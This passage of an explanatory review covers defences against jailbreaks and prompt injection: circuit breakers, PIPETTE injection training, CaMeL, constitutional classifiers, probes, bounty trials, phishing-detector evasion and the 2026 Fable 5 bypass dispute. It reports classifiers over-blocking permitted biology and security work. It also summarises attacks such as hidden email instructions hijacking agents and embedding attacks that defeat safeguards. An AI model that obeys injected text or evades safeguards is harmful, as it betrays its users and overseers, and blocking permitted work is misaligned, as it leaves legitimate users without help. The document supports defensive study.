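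Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with refusal training and training on embeddings. They ran six tests on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, one of which used plain harmful requests. In the most successful test, the original model gave harmful answers 48.8% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the combination. The score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The combination took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much on a similar model. The automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates of harmful answers may be lower. But the researchers still found working jailbreaks by hand.

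The method also weakened backdoors when the trigger was unknown. Ordinary adversarial training can fail to do this, and in one earlier experiment it strengthened a backdoor.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did not train against attacks at all. Their method changes how the model represents harmful text, so that it cannot easily continue writing it. If r₀ is the original model's representation of a harmful passage and r the new model's, training minimises

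max(0, cos(r, r₀)).

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss pushes the new representation away from the old one. For harmless text, a second loss penalises any distance between the two. A developer has to collect examples of harmful outputs but does not have to foresee the prompts that might produce them.

The table gives average success rates over nine attacks and a test with plain harmful requests. The last column is a score for ordinary conversation.

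| Model | Harmful answers | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, trained with R2D2 | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for attacks on the embeddings of the two protected models. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that a few simple changes to such attacks raised the success rate to 100%. The models could therefore still produce harmful answers, and the original test was too weak. The result does not prove that prompts would work equally well, because only someone with a model's parameters can alter its embeddings.

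Rando and colleagues see a parallel with the detectors of adversarial images that failed once attackers adapted to them. They also cite work in which representation-based methods did not reliably prevent harmful answers.

### Longer reasoning

In a 2025 OpenAI study led by Wojciech Zaremba, researchers used extra computation when the models answered instead of during training. They let reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, reason for longer, and did no adversarial training for the tasks. On many tasks, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. Howe and colleagues cite the study as evidence that longer reasoning can reliably improve robustness.

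Longer reasoning did not always help. The main exception was harmful requests where the rules left room for interpretation, since more reasoning does not settle what an unclear rule forbids. Attackers could also target the reasoning itself, for example by getting a model to reason less. Longer reasoning is therefore most promising where the correct behaviour is clear, as when an agent has to ignore instructions in a web page.

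### When more injection data gave weaker agents

Refusing is a poor defence against prompt injection. A model facing a jailbreak can reject the whole request, but an agent reading an email with hidden instructions still has to use the rest of the email to finish its user's task. Developers therefore use automated tools to collect successful injections and train agents to ignore them.

In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues reported that training on a larger collection of injections can produce a weaker agent. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They trained agents on each collection and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark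 of everyday office and travel tasks. As part of a system called PIPETTE, they also built a third tool that earns an extra reward for injections that use a new strategy.

The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The agents learned either through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, or by imitating correct actions.

| Agent and training method | PISmith data | RL-Hammer data | PIPETTE data |
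|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 8 | 6 | 2 |

PISmith's data produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so comparing them reveals little about the effect of quantity. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates apply to tasks already known to be vulnerable.

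The last column shows that PIPETTE's collections were the largest, so quantity is not harmful in itself. He and colleagues blame repetition. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, it tends to reword it, and an agent trained on thousands of variations learns to resist only that strategy. By their measure, the first two tools' collections soon stopped covering new strategies. However, they used a language model to do the scoring without checking it against human judgement, and they do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

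Standard training also made agents less useful. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training on the first two collections and between 15% and 30% afterwards. It completed 41% with the full PIPETTE system, which also trains the agent to check each planned action against the user's request and gives it feedback on individual tokens as well as the final outcome.

He and colleagues then attacked three PIPETTE agents with searches that refined each injection over about 250 attempts. One search came from Nasr and colleagues, who had bypassed twelve published defences. It hijacked an unprotected OpenAI open model on 92.5% of the 40 tasks and the PIPETTE version on 10%, the highest rate among the three PIPETTE agents. But the searches used a small attacking model and no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a fully adaptive attack might succeed more often.

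### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

All of these defences depend on how a model responds to hostile text. CaMeL, introduced in 2025 by a team led by Edoardo Debenedetti, is designed to limit the consequences if hostile text deceives the model. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the information the program needs. The system also controls where data may go.

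Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The plan is to read the amount and account number, then make the payment. Instructions hidden in the invoice cannot add a step that forwards the user's emails, because the plan was complete before any model read the invoice. The sender could still put a false account number on the invoice. Preventing that requires a rule about the data, such as allowing payments only to known accounts.

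He and colleagues compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, using five sets of prewritten injections. The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Attacker's task completed | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PIGuard, which discards suspicious data | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
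| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

PIPETTE did best on every measure, in a test that its own designers ran. Its low attack success rate depends on the agent recognising injections, so a better attack could raise it. CaMeL's rate is also low, but for a different reason. Its plan is already fixed, so no injection, however persuasive, can add an unauthorised tool call to it.

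That protection makes the agent less flexible. CaMeL cannot fully plan a task such as "do what my manager asks in this email" in advance, because the steps depend on text that it withholds from the planning model. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by about four percentage points without an attack and seven under attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the rate by five points under attack and had no effect without one.

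## Red-team trials of guard classifiers

CaMeL limits what an injected instruction can make an agent do, but it does not help when the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Developers use guard classifiers against this misuse. People can word a forbidden request in endless ways, so no fixed test set covers them all. The most informative evidence about these guards therefore comes from trials in which developers pay people to get past them.

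### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a guard that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. They built it in four steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
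2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and answers on both kinds of topic.
3. Translate, reword and otherwise vary these examples, so that the guard learns to recognise the content in many forms.
4. Train one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.

After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The user has already seen the text up to that point. In a test, the guard stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

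Training the guard on examples of permitted topics, as well as forbidden ones, improved robustness by more than 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms. Without those examples, the guard is worse at telling a chemistry student from a weapon maker, and the developer has to raise the blocking threshold to avoid blocking students.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit allowed the guard to raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

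The limits on false alarms have to be low because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 includes a request for help with a weapon, and the guard catches 95% of these. In a million conversations, it blocks nine or ten harmful ones. It also blocks about 3,800 harmless ones if its false alarm rate is 0.38%, or about 500 if the rate is 0.05%.

### The 2025 results

The best-known figures come from an automated test of new jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical weapons information. The success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an estimate based on about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations. They affected chemistry questions more, blocking an additional 3.4% of those from users and 26% of those in GPQA, a postgraduate-level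 test.

The human trial used an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

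The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. The trial shows that a very strict guard can withstand thousands of hours of attacks. This result does not apply to the more permissive guard in the automated test, which the participants never attacked.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. It worked because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. A real attacker would still have got the information. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme on the first generation, whereas the 2025 paper counts none.

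The focus on universal jailbreaks rests on an argument about tasks with many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If the guard lets through full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest, the average chance per step is 77%. The chance of completing a 50-step task then falls from 7.7% (0.95^50) to about two in a million (0.77^50). The calculation, which Sharma and colleagues present only as an illustration, treats every step as independent and allows no second attempts, although a novice could ask again after a failure.

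### Judging the answer together with the prompt

The first design can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the older design.

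To reduce computation, the developers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not block the user, so the developers can set that stage's threshold low. Together with other improvements, this cut the guard's computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

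### Linear probes

The final version replaces the small first-stage model with a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the guarded model's own representations as its input. For the token at position t, it computes

p_t = σ(w·ψ_t + b),

where ψ_t is the list of the model's internal values at that token, joined together from all layers, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. This is the same kind of classifier as the early spam filters, with internal values in place of words. The model has already computed these values in order to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

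A probe that judges each token separately raises too many false alarms, because one misleading token is enough to stop an answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw score, z_t = w·ψ_t + b, over the last 16 tokens. Suppose 15 harmless tokens each score −4 and one chemical name scores +6, which alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm. The average score is (15 × −4 + 6)/16, or about −3.4, which gives a probability of 3.3%. If all 16 tokens score +2, the probability is 88%. In use, the guard keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, since this requires storing only one number.

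The training labels cause another difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to e raised to its averaged score, so a token with a score of +3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Rating the shared opening as harmless therefore adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

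On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The two combined did better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of both scores. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a large model.

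### How much the counts show

Cunningham and colleagues tested each version in a bounty programme with eight forbidden questions. They counted a serious weakness whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from these counts, assuming that weaknesses turn up independently of one another.

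| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per million queries (95% interval) | Traffic refused | Compute, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10–32) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1–32) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3–21) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

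The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older design's, but its interval contains almost all of the older design's interval. If both systems were equally weak, a split at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as 13 to 2 would still occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a difference that large from the older design about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the new approach is better, but it is not enough to rank the three newer versions.

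The true uncertainty is larger, because the trials differed in more than the guard. The older design protected a different Claude model than the other designs did. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions and changed the payments to favour universal jailbreaks. The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort, because if one participant sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, the rate of weaknesses found per query falls even though the guard has not improved.

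Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and none got all eight answers. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on requiring all eight. Cunningham and colleagues elsewhere define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. The single serious weakness in the final system, which took 30 hours to find, meets that definition.

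A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part. No participant got all eight answers from the two-stage version either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention these jailbreaks in a footnote and do not include them in their rates.

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions. Its 0.05% comes from a month in which it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The figure includes everything the guard flagged, including any requests that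 were actually harmful.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. With these weights, a change that causes one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts is worthwhile only if it catches at least ten more percentage points of attacks.

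In their experiments, a simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, some with nearly a million tokens, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful request in the average. A probe that used the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3%.

The same probe missed 42% of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a classifier, missed 21%. Combining the two gave the best results, with Gemini consulted on the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe was unsure. But Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the guard.

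### Recorded attacks and small benchmarks

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the developer Reflection AI tested on recorded attacks instead of live ones. The probe is a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, trained on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work. The researchers set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. It flagged only 0.56% of a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions, so a false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing what traffic it was measured on.

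They then replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made against the unguarded system. Counting attacks that the probe flagged as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this test was not adaptive. Even so, at least one attack succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, compared with 77 without the probe. A persistent attacker needs only one success, so the number of behaviours with a successful attack is more relevant than the success rate per attempt.

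Results from small benchmarks are weaker still. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard small enough to run on an ordinary processor, but nobody tried to break it. On the team's own 50 prompts, the guard scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. On 200 unfamiliar prompts from a public benchmark, it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only about 75% of the time.

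### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system tested. For requests about biological misuse, the time needed rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. The newer guard made a jailbreak much slower to find but hardly less effective, as the attacks worked on 89% of requests, compared with 98% for the older model.

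The times varied just as widely between systems of the same period. In one comparison, a universal jailbreak took 20 minutes for a model whose parameters were public and five hours for a well-defended closed model. Times also varied within a single model, from 10 minutes for one kind of harmful request to five hours for biological misuse. Developers often build guards for only one type of harm, so a strong result for biological weapons is weak evidence of robustness against fraud or cyberattacks. Across models, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

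These times are not comparable with Anthropic's. The institute reports how long its experts took on individual systems, while Anthropic adds up the hours of many participants of varying skill, most of whom found nothing. Seven hours of expert time could therefore indicate a stronger or weaker guard than 30 hours of a bounty hunter's time.

### What timed attacks can measure

A red-team trial tests only the attacks its participants think of, so it cannot certify that a classifier is robust. It also cannot measure robust accuracy, which requires a fixed set of inputs and a fixed attack. Participants choose their own prompts, learn from earlier failures and stop when they run out of time or reach the payment threshold. Anthropic's first bounty paid in full for half-detailed answers, so participants had little reason to seek more detailed ones.

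A trial estimates how much effort a given group of attackers needs to break a classifier, and the estimate is imprecise even when no attack succeeds. If successes arrive at random at a steady rate, zero successes in 1,736 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to one every 580 hours. A team of ten working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half.

The estimate also applies only to the first person who finds an attack. The 10-minute result at the AI Security Institute came from a weakness that was already public, and finding it for the first time may have taken far longer. A guard that takes 30 hours to break may therefore stop working against almost everyone once someone publishes the method, until the developer fixes the weakness.

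Trials can also understate how well a deployed system is protected. Anthropic's participants could keep trying after the guard had blocked them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that a blocked answer triggers an automated review, with human reviewers where needed, and that misuse can lead to account suspension.

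## Evidence from deployed systems

In a bounty programme, the developer invites and pays people to attack a guard. People who attack a deployed classifier want to get a scam page or a spam message through, and they have no reason to report how they did it. Spam filters have faced such attackers for more than two decades, so the record of real attacks is much longer for ordinary classifiers than for language models.

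### How phishing pages get past detectors

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords. Blocklists stop only pages that someone has already reported, so some security companies also use neural networks that compare a page's appearance with the real pages of many brands.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra et al., 2023) describes one company's detector, which labels a page phishing if it closely resembles a brand's page but is not one of that brand's own, and treats it as harmless if the resemblance is weak. Pages between these two thresholds go into a queue for human analysts, and users can open them in the meantime. Companies tune such detectors to keep false alarms rare, so the detectors miss many phishing pages.

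In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined phishing samples that a detector of this kind had been uncertain about. There were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone, and the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then studied 100 phishing pages that the detector had handled badly and tried to infer why. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints their counts of the changes found in these pages, and the table shows the most common ones. Some pages combined several changes.

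| Inferred change | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

None of these changes requires computing a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that such tricks have been known for decades. However, the counts are guesses about intent that only the attackers could confirm, since a blurry logo may just be a careless copy.

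In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 451,514 phishing pages collected from July 2021 to July 2023. The detectors performed much worse than on the curated datasets in their original papers. One caught 78% of phishing pages but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones. Some attackers had changed a logo's colours or, in one case, written "facebook" in capital letters. Others had removed the logo, which prevents detectors that rely on it from identifying the brand.

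Ji and colleagues also attacked the detectors with small computed changes to logos, which worked too and transferred from one detector to another. If attackers rarely use gradients, the reason must therefore be something other than the detectors' robustness.

### Why cheap tricks are often enough

Attackers have little reason to compute gradients when they can evade a phishing detector by stretching a logo. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade such a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, but researchers usually count queries and ignore the attacker's working time.

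Gradient attacks are also harder to use against a complete system than against a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block bulk activity, including the repeated queries that many attacks need. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An attack that fools only the neural network does not get spam past the other layers. The system also delays its response, so a spammer cannot easily tell what triggered it.

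Attackers face similar obstacles with systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally cannot query these systems or see their gradients. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one independently. The paper regards simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

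A phishing page must also deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded a real detector to 126 people who did not know the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people recognised others as fake. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* reports two further studies with 470 participants, which found that typing errors often got a page past detectors but made people suspicious. Replacing the entire background fooled both detectors and people. That change is far larger than usual perturbation budgets allow, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' objection that real attackers need not make their changes invisible.

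### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build or protect these systems give a broader but less precise picture. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would harm them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. One analyst, who was more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". These answers show what organisations feared in 2020 and are not evidence of attacks they had experienced.

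Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about actual incidents. Twenty-four (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but five of them described a problem specific to machine learning. Of the rest, nine gave no usable detail, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

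Even the five relevant cases were ambiguous. Three involved evasion, but in two of these, driverless cars misread images and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other two involved poisoning. In one, workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work. Another participant described a malware detector that got worse after one family of malware came to dominate its training data. A badly configured filter was the cause, although the problem looked like poisoning.

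One reply did describe users of a website probing its spam and abuse filters by trying different comments to find out what triggered them, then sharing what they had learned. Lowd and Meek had studied this trial-and-error attack on classifiers in 2005.

A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their systems. In the survey, 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion, and 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box evasion. Outsiders could usually make either very few queries or an unlimited number. No queries were allowed by 36.5% of participants, while about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that published black-box attacks most often need.

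In the survey, outsiders could access the training data in only 6.6% of cases. But 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker could plant a backdoor in one of those models without access to the participants' own data. About a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the main access questions, so the true shares could be higher. The survey measured only opportunities for attack, so it doesn't show how often attacks happened.

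### Why incident records undercount attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. Yet one company's phishing detector produced thousands of doubtful cases in one month. An incident enters a public record only if someone notices it, recognises the cause and reports it. When a phishing page gets through, the victim may never learn that a classifier had checked it. A security company also has little reason to publicise such failures, because that could help other attackers.

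Public records also include events that were not malicious. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed "real-world" cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It put attacks that academics had carried out without malice in a separate category, and some of these targeted systems in commercial use. A count of recorded incidents can therefore include research demonstrations while missing some criminal attacks.

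The lack of recorded gradient attacks is only weak evidence that they do not happen. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove the claim in their title. The evidence that simple tricks work is much stronger, because it comes from pages that real attackers put online.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

Public disputes about a language model bypass can begin before anyone has shown that the bypass caused harm. In June 2026, one such dispute took a leading model offline for more than two weeks. The fullest account is the developer's own, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

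On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

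The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The concern was serious because the safeguards were there to restrict the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 does this better than all but the most skilled human experts, and a complete bypass would have given any Fable 5 user the same abilities.

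Anthropic replied that this bypass had not done so. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic described the work as routine cyber defence that its safeguards had blocked only as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software vulnerability disclosure, also considered the work shown to be routine defence.

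The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the results in the Amazon report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It does not show what the same technique could have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, but describes no experiment on harder targets.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic had added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware noted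 that Fable 5 itself can still find the vulnerabilities, so the protection depends on the classifier recognising the request.

The 99% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or say whether anyone adapted the technique to the new classifier. A filter trained to recognise a particular attack should do well against it, but the re-tests by Tramèr and colleagues showed that this reveals little about how it would do against new attacks. A 1% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, although real attempts are not independent and a provider may notice them. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

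Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. An outside assessment is better evidence than the developer's own, but here the developer reports the assessment without giving the underlying results.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In effect, this lowers the classifiers' threshold for blocking a request.

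A simple model of the effect assumes that harm scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The last column also assumes a jailbreak that lowers the score of every harmful request by 1.

| Blocking threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests missed with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
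| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Lowering the threshold makes the jailbreak much less useful, because the attacker has to lower the score further, but it also blocks seven times as many harmless requests.

In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware, which offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. The classifiers should block all of these.
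- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this work every day, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic can better verify who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large share as part of the safety margin.
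- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and installing security updates. Any blocks here are probably false alarms.

Anthropic also uses the margin to judge how serious a bypass is. It calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests inside the margin, and it places all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic decides where the margin ends, so outsiders need to see the unlocked answers to check its judgement.

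Anthropic says that the classifier added after the Amazon report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how often. Over-blocking inconveniences legitimate users, and the security company ESET reported in September 2026 that attackers can also exploit it.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it believed the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change made on 7 August, for which the company consulted experts, rewrote the constitution behind the classifier, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

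Most of the biology requests blocked at launch did not need blocking by Anthropic's revised standard. Users can now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. The system still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

Raising the threshold would also have reduced the number of blocks, but the classifier would have missed more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it does not report the rate of missed attacks. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% reduction came from more accurate classification rather than a more permissive threshold.

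### A proposed severity scale

The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
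- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a severity of 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum severity level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they must not lower it.

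Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with the software vulnerability Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would also score low, since weaker models could do the same work.

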